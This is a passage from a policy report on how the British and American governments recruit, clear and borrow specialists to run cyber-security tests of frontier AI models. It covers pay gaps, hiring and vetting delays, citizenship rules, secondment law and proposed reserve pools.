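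The payments went to nearly half of CISA's employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Slashes Pay Incentives at Already Weakened Cyber Agency* (2025), and to more than 70 per cent of its Cybersecurity Division, according to one of Cybersecurity Dive's sources. Any CISA staff who work on the classified benchmark would most likely come from that division. A narrower scheme could have cut the waste without threatening the pay of CISA's specialists.

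The armed forces nearly had a similar problem in October 2026. Military cyber staff were expecting pay cuts when a new scheme, Cyber Mastery Incentive Pay, replaced their existing supplements. Days before it was due to start, the Pentagon let the services keep the old payments for another year (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP ‘transition plan’*). A specialist deciding whether to stay has good reason to value such a supplement less than the same amount in salary.

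### Why some people accept less

AISI has nevertheless hired more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times reported that many had walked away from multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to do what some called a "tour of duty" in government. Xander Davies, who leads one of AISI's red teams, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold his early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest, a choice he called "expensive" but right.

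This is strong evidence that a government can hire excellent people despite low pay. It is weaker evidence about how many it could hire, because reporters who visit AISI meet the people who accepted its offers, not those who refused. The newspaper gives no number for "many". The people who can most easily afford a pay cut are also unusual, since some are young and others have already made money from company shares.

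Government work has attractions that a company would struggle to match. A tester at Anthropic mostly works on Anthropic's models, while AISI offers access to unreleased models from several developers. It also promises opportunities to publish and freedom from product pressure. These claims come from recruitment pages, but they have some independent support. The Federation of American Scientists reports that many leading industry researchers have been seeking university posts at drastically lower salaries because they want more research freedom.

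A government can lose these advantages quickly. AISI went 17 days without new models in the autumn of 2026, and CISA had no access to Mythos Preview when it most needed it. ABC News reported in November that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research". Researchers who want to publish now have less reason to accept its salary. Letting staff publish work that is safe to release would cost far less than matching company pay.

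A limited tour also makes the cost easier to bear. In the worked examples, two years in government would cost the London evaluator about £333,000 before tax and the Washington evaluator about $685,000. These sums are large but much smaller than the cost of a whole career in government, and the experience may lead to a better job afterwards.

### Hiring people and keeping them

Tours help with recruitment but make retention harder. If AISI's 100 technical staff stayed for two years on average, AISI would have to hire about 50 people a year to remain the same size. That turnover might be acceptable for machine-learning engineers, who bring recent knowledge of the models from their companies, but it would be worse for the people who build cyber ranges, because they are harder to replace.

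Pay may also matter more the longer someone stays. Recruits know AISI's salary when they join and have decided they can live on it. After two years they have tested the newest models from several developers, which makes them more valuable to a company, but AISI's pay range may not have risen. Someone at Level 7 has no higher technical level to reach.

Senior people have left AISI. Its careers page quotes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director, but doesn't explain why they left. Some departures have nothing to do with pay. Jade Leung gave up her full-time post for personal reasons, and the White House removed one CAISI director within days.

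General staff surveys can't settle how much pay matters. Britain's Civil Service People Survey and the US Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey, which the Office of Personnel Management cancelled in 2025, measure staff's satisfaction with their pay and their intention to leave. They can show that staff who dislike their pay are more likely to want to leave, but not whether a pay rise would keep them.

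Exit data would be more useful if agencies recorded each leaver's level, new employer and new pay. Agencies would also need the same details for candidates who turned down offers, who do not appear in exit data. Neither AISI nor CAISI publishes this information for its evaluators.

If CISA had kept records of who received its payments, researchers could have tested whether the money reduced resignations by comparing similar employees who did and didn't get it. The end of the scheme offers another way to test this, because staff in non-cyber posts were due to lose their payments almost six months before the specialists. That comparison would be difficult, since CISA was also losing people to job cuts and the two groups have very different job prospects outside government.

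## Delays from hiring rules and security clearances

A specialist who accepts a government job may still wait months to begin its most sensitive work. In the United States, the time from a vacancy to a first classified test is roughly seven to eight months if the person hired has no security clearance (official permission to handle classified information, given after a background investigation). In Britain it may take about four months, but that estimate relies on an official target because the government does not publish actual times. Much cyber testing needs no clearance, so a government can avoid a large part of the delay by keeping that work unclassified.

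### Which tests need a clearance

Whether a tester needs a clearance depends on the information the job involves, not on how dangerous the model is. A capture-the-flag task on a commercial model uses a company's product and an invented puzzle, so people without clearances can write, run and score it. The same is true of most cyber ranges, unless the range copies a real network whose layout is secret.

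UK AISI's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* requires recruits to pass a criminal record check and the baseline personnel security standard, the lowest level of British government screening. AISI strongly prefers people who are eligible for the next level, a counter-terrorist check, and some roles need more. The document lists testing Mythos Preview before its release as an example of the team's daily work, so people with only the baseline check can apparently test unreleased models.

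Testers need clearances to work on the classified US benchmark, to use classified networks or to build threat scenarios from intelligence about foreign hackers. Some AISI jobs require clearance for such work. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* reproduces an advertisement for one, which calls for Security Check clearance, the middle of three levels, and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting, the highest.

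An institute can therefore have uncleared staff build and run most tests, while a few cleared colleagues interpret the results. But uncleared staff may spend weeks on a range that imitates the wrong kind of target, and a cleared colleague who sees the mistake may not be allowed to explain it.

### From vacancy to first day in Washington

The average US federal hire took 101 days in the 2024 financial year, according to OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals*, and the target for 2026 and 2027 is 80 days. The period measured in OPM's *Time-to-Hire data* runs from when a manager's need for a new employee is confirmed, before the job is advertised, to the employee's first day, so the applicant's own wait is slightly shorter. The average covers every occupation at 24 large agencies, so it is only a rough guide for cyber specialists.

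Agencies can shorten this stage with direct-hire authority, which lets them skip most of the usual ranking and selection rules when candidates are scarce. The America First Policy Institute reports that OPM has authorised it for technical AI jobs through 2028, and that CAISI used it when advertising for a cyber offence specialist. The institute considers finding suitable candidates a bigger problem than choosing between them. Candidates hired this way still need a background investigation.

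Three other routes, meant to bring in outside experts quickly, routinely take three to six months, which is about as long as an ordinary federal hire, or longer, according to *Building AI Surge Capacity* by LawAI, a legal research institute. LawAI also found that hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to recruit and assess these experts quickly, a problem that changing the legal rules would not fix.

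### The wait for a Top Secret clearance

"High-risk" vetting cases, which include Top Secret clearances, took an average of 148 days from the first paperwork to the final decision in January to March 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The Performance Accountability Council, which published the report and oversees vetting across the US government, projected an average of 146 days for April to June. The January to March average was well below the 220 days of July to September 2025 but still almost twice the target of 75.

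The investigation accounts for a little under half of this time. From April to June, it averaged 67 days for the fastest 90 per cent of cases and 82 days for all cases. The council used to report only the lower figure but now reports both. Its 146-day total still excludes the slowest tenth, so the average for all cases is probably at least two weeks longer.

An agency can let the exploit writer begin unclassified work during this wait, after a preliminary determination based on the application forms, fingerprints and a few especially informative records. In high-risk cases, this determination took 24 days on average. About 80 per cent of new workers start this way, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), although only about half of agencies supplied data.

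If the agency starts the clearance paperwork 24 days before the recruit's first day, the clearance arrives on day 223 (101 − 24 + 146). If the agency waits until the first day, it arrives on day 247 (101 + 146). The recruit could then take part in a classified test, unless the work also requires access to especially sensitive intelligence, which can take longer to get. LawAI estimates that a Top Secret clearance with that access takes six months to over a year.

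Defence contractors wait longer for the clearance itself. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, most recently reported an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. Its earlier figure of 227 days, in *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), covered only the fastest 90 per cent of cases, so the wait has not necessarily grown. A defence research centre that can make a job offer within a week may lose most of that advantage while recruits wait for clearance.

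### A growing backlog and unreliable data

Most investigations go through the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). Its backlog fell from a peak of 725,000 cases in April 2018 to about 100,000 by January 2026, according to ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's Identity Crisis* (2026). It then began to rise again. The council's main report gives 121,000 cases for April to June, while its supplement gives more than 152,000. The supplement also mentions 27,000 follow-up investigations of alerts about people who already hold clearances. Adding those to 121,000 gives 148,000, so the two backlog figures may cover different sets of cases.

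The council attributes the rise to these follow-ups and to more requests from the armed forces and other agencies. It calls the increase concerning and warns that investigations may slow again. The improvement in early 2026 is therefore a poor basis for planning. It is also recent, since GAO found that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance rose steadily from 2022 to 2025.

Even the official averages may be wrong. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) reported significant reliability problems in the data. According to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a post on a recruitment blog, GAO found 86 per cent of the agencies' timing data inaccurate, and a third of it was off by more than 20 per cent. An error of 20 per cent in the 146-day figure would be about a month, so the exploit writer's seven to eight months could easily be six or nine.

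### Interim clearances and transfers

An interim clearance lets someone see some classified material while the full investigation continues, whereas a preliminary determination only lets a recruit start work. Interim clearances normally exclude the most sensitive intelligence, so a tester with one might be able to run a classified task but not read the reports that explain why it matters. If investigators later find a serious problem, the agency has to withdraw access, but the person may already have seen a good deal of classified material.

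Transfers save far more time, because an agency that accepts another agency's clearance does not need to investigate the person again. A transfer within the Pentagon takes up to two days, according to the council's supplement. There is no comparable figure for the whole government, and a move from the Pentagon to the Commerce Department may take longer. Agencies can also have their own requirements, such as the NSA's polygraph test.

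CAISI requires a current Top Secret clearance for its cyber post, which avoids nearly all of the 146 days but rules out people from AI companies who have never needed a clearance. Those people often have the most recent experience of frontier models.

An agency loses much more work when recruits can't start until they are cleared. CISA had roughly 250 people waiting for clearances in September. If they all need Top Secret clearances and wait an average of 146 days, the agency loses about 100 years of work in total. If they need only Secret clearances, for which the council projects 82 days, it loses about 56 years.

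### AISI's exceptions to open competition

British civil service jobs normally go to the best candidate in a fair and open competition. In 2024 AISI told the Civil Service Commission, which enforces this rule, that it was competing for people used to much faster hiring. In their field, people normally start work one week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). One week sounds too short for an average, since most people have to give notice to their current employer, but even a month would be fast by government standards.

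The law lets the Commission exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. A department usually needs separate permission for each such appointment at senior levels. For AISI, the Commission tried "class approvals", which let the institute appoint a small number of people without applying each time, if the jobs and the selection process met agreed conditions. Candidates still had technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reported regularly on how it used the approvals, and the Commission then increased its parent department's allowance and offered the scheme to other organisations.

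AISI used these exceptions for important jobs. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists AISI's head of testing, appointed in April 2025 for 24 months, and a head of alignment appointed five days later. The list guards against favouritism, because outsiders can see who got a job without a competition. But the time limit means AISI will lose its head of testing in April 2027 unless it extends the appointment or finds another way to keep the person.

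The Commission calls the pilot successful, and AISI grew to more than 100 technical staff. Neither the Commission nor AISI has published how many days the exceptions saved or how many of those staff were hired through them. The scheme probably helped, but AISI's mission and its access to unreleased models also attracted people. Faster hiring is useful only when there are jobs to fill, and AISI has since listed no open technical roles on its careers page.

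### How long vetting takes in Britain

Britain has three main levels of vetting: the counter-terrorist check, the Security Check and Developed Vetting. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, gives the last published targets in its *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting*. The vetting service was meant to finish 85 per cent of cases at the first two levels in 25 days, and 85 per cent of Developed Vetting cases in 95 days. The audit office found that the service was missing these targets badly. In April 2022 it completed only 7 per cent of Developed Vetting cases on time.

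Ministers say the service has recovered. According to Jarvis (2025), in *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, it finished a programme to stabilise its performance in April 2024 and is now meeting all its targets. But when an MP asked what share of Developed Vetting cases had met the 95-day limit in each of the previous six months, Jarvis (2025), in *Government Departments*, gave no figure. He wrote that the service regularly reviews its targets, so the 95-day limit may no longer apply. In April 2026, Jarvis (2026), in *Defence*, again declined to publish detailed data.

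The ministers' claim is plausible, because repeatedly misleading Parliament about a service that every department uses would be risky. But a candidate can't tell from it how long they will wait, since a service can meet an 85 per cent target while the other 15 per cent of cases take a year.

AISI's technical candidates go through one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. At one step a week, a British exploit writer would finish these three to six steps in 21 to 42 days. If AISI then requested Developed Vetting immediately and the case took 95 days, the candidate could join a classified test after 116 to 137 days in total. A job that needs only a Security Check would take 46 to 67 days, and the candidate's notice period could run at the same time.

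### The delay measured in model releases

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview on 26 June 2026 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 69 days later. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and had Mythos 5 in public use by 12 June, at most 66 days later. The table divides each delay by 69 days to show how many OpenAI release intervals pass before the candidate is ready.

| | United States | Britain |
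|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 101 days (OPM average, 2024) | 21–42 days (assumes one step a week) |
| Highest clearance | 146 days (Performance Accountability Council projection) | 95 days (NAO, target for 85 per cent of cases) |
| Overlap | 0–24 days | None |
| Total | 223–247 days | 116–137 days |
| Intervals between releases | 3.2–3.6 | 1.7–2.0 |

An American agency that opened a vacancy on the day GPT-5.6 appeared would therefore get a fully cleared tester in February 2027. At this pace, OpenAI would have released three more major models by then. The British institute, hiring from the same day, would be about one or two models behind. The comparison is partly unfair because the US figures are averages while the British ones combine an assumption with a target, so Britain's real delay could be considerably longer.

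Each employee goes through the delay only once, so it matters much less for a large, stable team than for one that is growing, has lost a key person or employs people for short periods. An American recruit who starts on day 101 and receives a clearance between days 223 and 247 spends 122 to 146 days, or 17 to 20 per cent of a two-year appointment, without access to classified work. In the meantime, the recruit can do unclassified tests if the agency has any.

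Long waits also drive some people away. The Performance Accountability Council admits that many qualified candidates have given up on government jobs because of the vetting process, but it gives no number. It plans to start surveying applicants about the process by the end of 2027.

### Citizenship and residence

According to NIST, all CAISSI employees must be US citizens and most of the centre's work is in person. The citizenship rule also covers jobs that involve only unclassified tests, so a Canadian or Indian researcher who has worked on frontier models in San Francisco for five years cannot join the staff, even to write capture-the-flag tasks. LawAI lists the exclusion of non-citizens, who make up a significant portion of AI experts in America, among the main obstacles to using outside talent in a crisis.

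AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. This is one of its biggest advantages over CAISI, since turning away good applicants makes hiring even harder for a government that pays less than the companies. The advantage mostly disappears for classified work, because the first two levels of British vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and Developed Vetting usually requires at least ten.

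A researcher who moved to London in December 2026 could start at AISI after the baseline check, but would usually not qualify for a Security Check until December 2028, when a 24-month appointment would end. They would not qualify for Developed Vetting until 2036.

Some British AI security work is closed to people who have not lived in the country long enough. The Alan Turing Institute's Offensive Security Unit, which is part of a government research programme, requires applicants to be eligible for Developed Vetting. They must give their nationality at birth and confirm that they have lived in Britain for ten years. If AISI adopted the same rule for its whole cyber team, it would lose much of its international pool of candidates.

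### Why governments vet strictly

The strongest reason for careful vetting is that one disloyal employee can do great damage. A tester may have access to an unreleased model without its usual safeguards, and may know which attacks it can carry out and which defences failed. If the government hosts the model, an insider could also try to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A foreign intelligence service that copied them would have the model permanently.

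Baxter (2026), in *Security screening mostly 'unimpeachable' but 'there are gaps'*, reported that in October 2026 Canada's public safety minister confirmed that a Canadian charged with espionage had been given a security clearance, and acknowledged gaps in the country's screening. The case supports better vetting, but it also shows that a clearance doesn't guarantee that its holder can be trusted. Agencies still need to limit what each tester can copy and keep records of who used a model.

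Vetting also protects some secrets better than others. Barring foreigners from unclassified tests at CAISSI does little to protect the models, because AI companies employ foreign nationals who have much more contact with the models than any government tester. It may reduce the risk to other information the centre's staff can see. The case for such restrictions is much stronger for the benchmark and for intelligence on foreign hackers, because the companies' staff do not normally have access to either.

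Britain's vetting rules may become stricter. In April 2026 the Prime Minister commissioned a review of national security vetting, led by Sir Adrian Fulford, after the case of Peter Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington. The *Vetting Review Terms of Reference* (2026) set out its scope, and the government has promised to publish a summary of the findings (Jarvis, 2026, *Government Departments*). AISI would wait longer for staff to be cleared if the review led to extra checks on everyone, but would hardly be affected if they applied only to ambassadors.

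### Faster and earlier clearances

The most promising reform is to process AI evaluators' security clearances first. Britain already lets departments request faster treatment for up to 3 per cent of their cases. The United States carried out about 142,800 Top Secret investigations in the 2025 financial year, so 100 evaluators would be 0.07 per cent of a year's cases. Giving them priority would barely delay other applicants and would not lower the standard for clearance. LawAI proposes a similar route for crises, with money for additional investigators. It would work better if agencies used it before a crisis, because even a fast investigation takes weeks.

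Automation will probably help less than its advocates hope. A DCSA official said that AI was cutting some background checks from months to hours by making many small decisions and passing the result to a person (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). DCSA also wants to make virtual interviews standard, keep a single record for each person and spend less staff time on low-risk cases. These changes should shorten the average wait. But AI researchers often have foreign colleagues, relatives and travel that someone has to examine, so their cases are less likely to count as simple. For defence contractors, the final decision takes up 52 per cent of the wait, so faster investigations alone would not shorten most of it.

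LawAI also wants agencies to grant more interim clearances, accept one another's clearances more readily and review a candidate's suitability for the job at the same time as the clearance. The last two changes add little risk because they reduce duplicated work and waiting without removing checks. Granting more interim clearances is riskier and makes most sense for testers who would see only a narrow set of tasks.

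Past drug use is a more divisive issue. LawAI argues that US standards may disqualify or discourage good candidates, especially from Silicon Valley, and proposes granting more waivers or counting only more recent use against candidates. Hidden drug use can make an employee vulnerable to blackmail, but that risk is much smaller when a candidate has admitted it and stopped. Clarifying the rules would help even if they stayed just as strict, since some people presumably don't apply because they assume they would fail.

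Governments could also clear specialists before they need them, including members of a reserve who keep their ordinary jobs. This would remove nearly all of the vetting delay in an emergency. Clearances have become easier to maintain because the United States has largely replaced periodic reinvestigations with continuous automated checks, but those checks produce alerts that must be investigated, which is already adding to the backlog. An agency would also have to sponsor each person and pay for clearances it might never use, though for a few dozen evaluators this would be worth doing to save five months.

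## Secondments, fellowships and reserve pools

A government can borrow a specialist instead of hiring one, through a secondment in which the person works for the government temporarily but remains an employee of another organisation. This can bring in recent knowledge of frontier models, but many of the people who know these models best work for the companies whose models need testing. US law makes those people the hardest to borrow. There is no public evidence that any American scheme has yet supplied someone who runs cyber tests.

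*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report from November 2025, is the fullest guide to the American rules. O'Brien, Williams and colleagues wrote it for the research groups LawAI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Cambridge ERA.

### Borrowing from universities and laboratories

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres. Staff must have worked for their home institution for at least 90 days. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it once for up to two more. The agency and the home institution negotiate how much of the salary the agency pays, from all of it to none, and a charitable foundation can fund the home institution's share. According to LawAI, borrowed staff can lead projects and assign work, but they cannot supervise federal employees, for example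 by rating their performance.

CAISSI could borrow useful people through the IPA. The evaluator METR is probably eligible as a non-profit, and the energy laboratories and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute count as federally funded research centres. A range builder from Sandia who already has a clearance could in principle spend two years at CAISSI while Sandia paid part of the salary. But either side can end the assignment at any time, and the government advises 30 days' notice but does not require it, so CAISSI could lose the range builder before the range is finished.

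CAISSI can also take guest researchers, who normally stay on their own institution's payroll and work with a host at NIST. In December 2025 the centre, then named CAISI, listed hosting guest researchers and collaborating with non-profits among the ways to work with it. Guest researchers could have helped with its cyber tests, but the listing is not evidence that any did.

### Borrowing from companies

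The IPA excludes for-profit companies, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, so an agency that wants a company's employee for a short time has to use another route. The table compares the main alternatives with the IPA and Tech Force, a federal programme for technologists.

| Route | Who pays | How long | Limits on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPA | Agency, lender or both | Two years, plus up to two more | Cannot supervise federal staff |
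| Expert or consultant | Agency, unless the person waives pay | No limit for occasional work; two years if more than half-time | Cannot supervise, do regular employees' work or cover staff shortages |
| "Critical hiring need" | Agency | 30 days, plus 30 more | Few |
| Tech Force | Agency | One to two years | Technical jobs under managers from the private sector |

The ban on doing regular employees' work is awkward for CAISSI, because its own staff already run cyber tests. An outside expert could probably advise on a test's design, but the centre's lawyers might object if the expert ran the test. The ban would matter less at CISA, which probably has no evaluation team.

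An appointment for a critical hiring need avoids that problem but is very short. LawAI reports that arranging building access, computers and accounts normally takes a few weeks. A three-week wait to start work would use up about a third of a 60-day appointment. A first Top Secret clearance takes much longer than the appointment, so this route suits unclassified tests or people who already have clearances.

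The Pentagon has a separate exchange programme that can take company employees for limited periods. The NSA is part of the Pentagon and could presumably use it, but CAISSI can't. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to extend the programme to AI jobs across the government.

### Fellowships and Tech Force

Horizon launched its AI Rapid Response Fellowship in June 2026 to move experienced technical and policy specialists into federal offices quickly. It wanted placements to begin "as soon as possible", but the launch is not evidence that any have begun. The legal route an agency uses determines who pays a fellow and what the fellow may do. If Horizon became the employer and lent fellows under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, each would first have to work for Horizon for 90 days, which would delay placements.

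Horizon also encourages people who know only AI or only security to apply if they are willing to learn the other quickly. This is sensible because so few people know both, but some fellows will need training before they can run a cyber test. Others will do policy work, so even a published count of placements would not show how many testers the fellowship had supplied.

Tech Force, which the federal personnel office (OPM) announced in December 2025, is much bigger. OPM plans cohorts of 1,000 fellows, with teams of about 30 to 40 at most large agencies. The programme received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to the America First Policy Institute. Executive Order 14409 then directed OPM to use Tech Force to expand cybersecurity hiring.

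None of these figures shows how many fellows have started work. Expressing interest also takes almost no effort, and most of the 35,000 people who did so presumably cannot write an exploit. The figures are good evidence that many technologists would consider a short period in government, but weak evidence about the supply of cyber testers, because Tech Force recruits for many kinds of technical jobs.

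CAISSI might also struggle to pay for a team. The policy institute proposes that Congress give OPM $50 million to cover a third of each fellow's salary. For a cohort of 1,000, that implies an average salary of about $150,000. At that salary, a team of 35 would cost CAISSI about $5.3 million a year without the subsidy, more than half of its $10 million appropriation, and $3.5 million with it.

Such a group can shrink quickly. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an earlier programme, the AI Corps, in 2024. LawAI reports that a number of them have since resigned or accepted the Trump administration's offers to leave. The AI Corps helped the department use AI, which is not evidence that its members tested frontier models.

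### The AI National Security Strategic Reserve

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, directed OPM to create an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. Horizon describes it as a vetted pool of outside AI experts the government can call on. Such a pool could help an agency that has to test two major models in the same month.

As far as public records show, the reserve was still only an instruction in early December 2026, with no announced members, budget or first call-up. OPM may have begun recruiting privately, since the reserve is meant for national security work, but it probably could not have built a new pool of cleared experts by then. If OPM had started on 5 June, taken the usual three to six months to hire people and waited the average 146 days for their clearances, the first members would be ready between late January and late April 2027. People who already had clearances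 could be ready sooner.

The terms of service will matter as much as the number of members. A reserve of 100 people would do little to help testers if most were policy specialists, if their employers could refuse to release them, or if ethics rules kept them away from the models they needed to test. The America First Policy Institute has proposed a similar Tech Force Reserve, whose members would keep their private jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. It suggests Congress authorise $100 million for a Pentagon pilot, to cover pay and security clearances.

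### Secondments into AISI

AISI's roughly 100 employees came from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times. The number on secondment is unknown because the newspaper does not separate them from people who changed jobs. Adam Beaumont, the former interim director, came from GCHQ, but it is unclear whether he was on secondment. AISI is therefore good evidence that a mix of backgrounds works, but not that secondments produced the mix.

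In a typical British secondment, the home employer keeps paying the salary, the department refunds some or all of it, and a manager in the department directs the daily work. An intelligence officer seconded from GCHQ on these terms would suit AISI well. The officer would already have a clearance and know how foreign hackers operate, and would not be paid in AI company shares. But GCHQ also needs such people, and the officer might know much less than an AI company's employee about getting the best performance from a model.

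Many university researchers use frontier models constantly and, as LawAI points out, do not yet have the large shareholdings that tie company staff to their employers. They also have breaks in the academic year. However, one expert told LawAI that academics can struggle to get leave from their universities, even with advance notice. Researchers used to long projects may also find a 30-day test uncomfortable.

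### Shares, rivals' secrets and the job afterwards

Suppose an OpenAI engineer joins CAISI for three months to run cyber tests and then returns to OpenAI. The engineer owns OpenAI shares, which could lose value if a test of OpenAI's next model goes badly. A bad result for Anthropic could help OpenAI. The engineer would also learn what rivals' unreleased models can do, and would still know it after going back.

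The engineer first discloses any shares and other financial interests to the agency's ethics officials, including shares that the engineer cannot sell yet. LawAI cites government guidance that a conflict can arise as soon as a company grants shares or options, even if the employee has to stay for years to receive them.

If the engineer keeps the shares, the usual remedy is recusal from the affected work. Federal criminal law bars employees from taking a substantial personal part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse, an outside employer or a company with which they are negotiating for a job. The engineer could not test OpenAI's models for CAISSI, and might have to avoid rivals' models too if a result could delay a competing release. Helping to design the classified benchmark could also be a problem, because the NSA uses it to help decide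 which of OpenAI's models to designate.

Selling the shares removes more of the conflict but costs the engineer much more. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and the engineer cannot sell any that the company has not yet handed over. OpenAI could hand them over early, but for a regular federal employee this might count as illegal outside pay for government work. Regular federal employees who have to sell can apply to postpone capital gains tax, but people with the special status for short-term service cannot.

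Selling would not remove every conflict either. If the engineer stayed on OpenAI's payroll or had agreed to go back, OpenAI's financial interests would still count as the engineer's own under the criminal law. The engineer would have to leave the company to remove the conflict completely.

The rules also limit later work. Former federal employees may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter in which they took a substantial personal part. People on IPA assignments may not advise others, including the organisation that lent them, in connection with the work they did. MIT's lawyers interpret the rule on representation more strictly and expect returning staff to stay out of the same matter entirely. An OpenAI engineer who prepares models for government testing could be barred from part of that job after returning from an assignment.

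Staff whom an agency expects to need for no more than 130 days in a year can avoid some of these rules as "special government employees". They can keep their company salary and accept shares the company hands over early. But they still have to stay out of matters that affect their finances, and the permanent limit on representing others applies to them too. The status therefore helps people afford the job more than it helps a company employee test that company's models.

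AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, may have given up a large sum by selling his early stake in Anthropic. He told The New York Times, "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all". The newspaper did not report the size of the stake. If it had been worth $50,000 at the beginning of 2023, it could have been worth up to $11 million at the valuation Anthropic was expected to reach in 2026, though the issue of new shares would have reduced this considerably.

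The sale made Hogarth more useful to AISI, because a chair who had to leave the room whenever Anthropic came up would have missed the discussions of Mythos Preview. But he has helped to lead AISI since its early days, while a tester on secondment might stay for three months. If that tester gave up the same amount of money as someone who stayed for three years, the tester would lose twelve times as much per month of service. A specialist might therefore accept the cost for a long appointment but not for a short one.

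An engineer seconded from OpenAI could sell their shares in the company and still learn its rivals' secrets. Confidentiality rules can forbid the engineer to tell OpenAI how Anthropic's model failed a test, but the engineer will remember it and might choose different research as a result. This matters particularly in Britain and the United States, where developers give access voluntarily. Anthropic could refuse access to an unreleased model if an OpenAI employee would be testing it, and that loss might outweigh the expertise the government gained.

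LawAI suggests information barriers that keep borrowed staff away from certain information and decisions. CAISI could, for example, assign company employees only to open-weight models, which anyone can download. This would protect rivals' secrets, though an OpenAI employee would still benefit if a competing open-weight model looked dangerous. Other staff would also have to test the closed American models, which matter most to the new testing programme.

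### The surge-capacity report's proposals

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that most of the relevant expertise is outside government, and that government could bring some of it in under existing rules, but not fast enough for a crisis. They draw on legal analysis and interviews with practitioners. Their legal findings are easy to check against the statutes and regulations. Their evidence of a shortage is weaker, because they had no precise staff figures and interviewed people who may have had an interest in more hiring.

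They also designed their proposals for emergencies that last days or weeks, whereas new models need testing all year. OpenAI released two major models 69 days apart in 2026, a pace of about five a year. If each test took 30 days, or about 22 working days, one reservist could work on all five releases in about 110 days. That is within the 130-day limit, but it would take more than two-fifths of the reservist's working year and cover only one developer. A reserve is therefore better suited to busy periods than to replacing a permanent team.

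#### A reserve corps

The report's most ambitious proposal, published seven months before NSPM-11 ordered a similar pool, is a national AI reserve corps. Members would get clearances in advance, train together perhaps twice a year and have job protections like those of military reservists. Joint training would help because someone who has never used CAISI's software may slow the team down during a 30-day test.

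The weakness of a reserve corps is that companies would need their experts at the same time as the government. If a new model proved unexpectedly dangerous, its developer would want its best security people working on it. The law could protect reservists' jobs, but that would not remove the conflict of interest, which would be strongest for the people who knew the model best. The corps would therefore need many members from universities, laboratories and non-profits, even if company employees had more recent experience.

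LawAI considered the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NIST as hosts for a corps. Several researchers at frontier companies said they would be less likely to join a Homeland Security programme, because of the department's reputation for bureaucracy and their objections to its work. LawAI also doubted that CAISSI had enough resources to run a corps. NSPM-11 gave the job to OPM, which knows federal hiring but is poorly placed to judge whether a candidate can build a cyber range, so testers at CAISSI and the NSA would need to help choose the members.

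#### An inventory of existing staff

The cheapest proposal is for agencies to list the AI security specialists they already have, along with their clearances and their experience of combining AI with fields such as cyber security. LawAI thinks agencies could do this within months and without new laws. The list might show that the NSA or an energy laboratory had someone to lend, though it would not create any new testers. Agencies may have more of these specialists than managers realise, since GAO found in 2023 that the Pentagon had significant problems identifying its AI workforce.

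An inventory would also help governments decide whom to borrow. One person interviewed for the report said the cyber agencies had an acute shortage of staff who could manage projects combining AI and cyber security. If that is right, borrowing more exploit writers would achieve little until the agencies had someone to direct their work.

#### Easier borrowing from companies

LawAI wants Congress either to create a new hiring route for AI security experts or to open the IPA to companies. OPM could create a new route more quickly, but only Congress could allow much freedom over pay. Congress has created narrow routes before, such as one that lets the State Department appoint up to 25 people to cyber posts in one of its bureaus.

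The main objection is that companies could influence the officials who oversee them. LawAI replies that the risk is smaller in a crisis, because borrowed experts would stay briefly and solve specific technical problems instead of making policy. This is convincing for experts who help stop a cyberattack, but much less so for those who test models, because testing involves judgement. A tester who puts little effort into elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe, and the NSA may then decide not to designate it.

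LawAI suggests time limits, reports to Congress and a ban on making policy, but none of these would reveal a half-hearted test. It would be more effective for a permanent employee to set the computing budget and decide when testing ends, and for a second tester with no connection to the company to repeat part of the work. Both safeguards require the government to have capable staff of its own.

### Outside money and lost knowledge

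Borrowed staff can be very cheap for the government. If a foundation paid for five IPA assignments at CAISI, the centre could double a cyber team of about five without spending its appropriation on the new salaries. But the centre would depend on a donor for half the team, and the donor could stop paying or prefer a different kind of research. Publishing who pays for each assignment would let outsiders judge the risk, and barring donors from choosing projects would reduce it.

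Company money is a greater worry because the company has a direct interest in the results. The administration also wants closer ties with developers. NSPM-11 directs the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Such relationships can help agencies obtain models and borrow staff, but may make officials reluctant to publish a result that embarrasses a partner.

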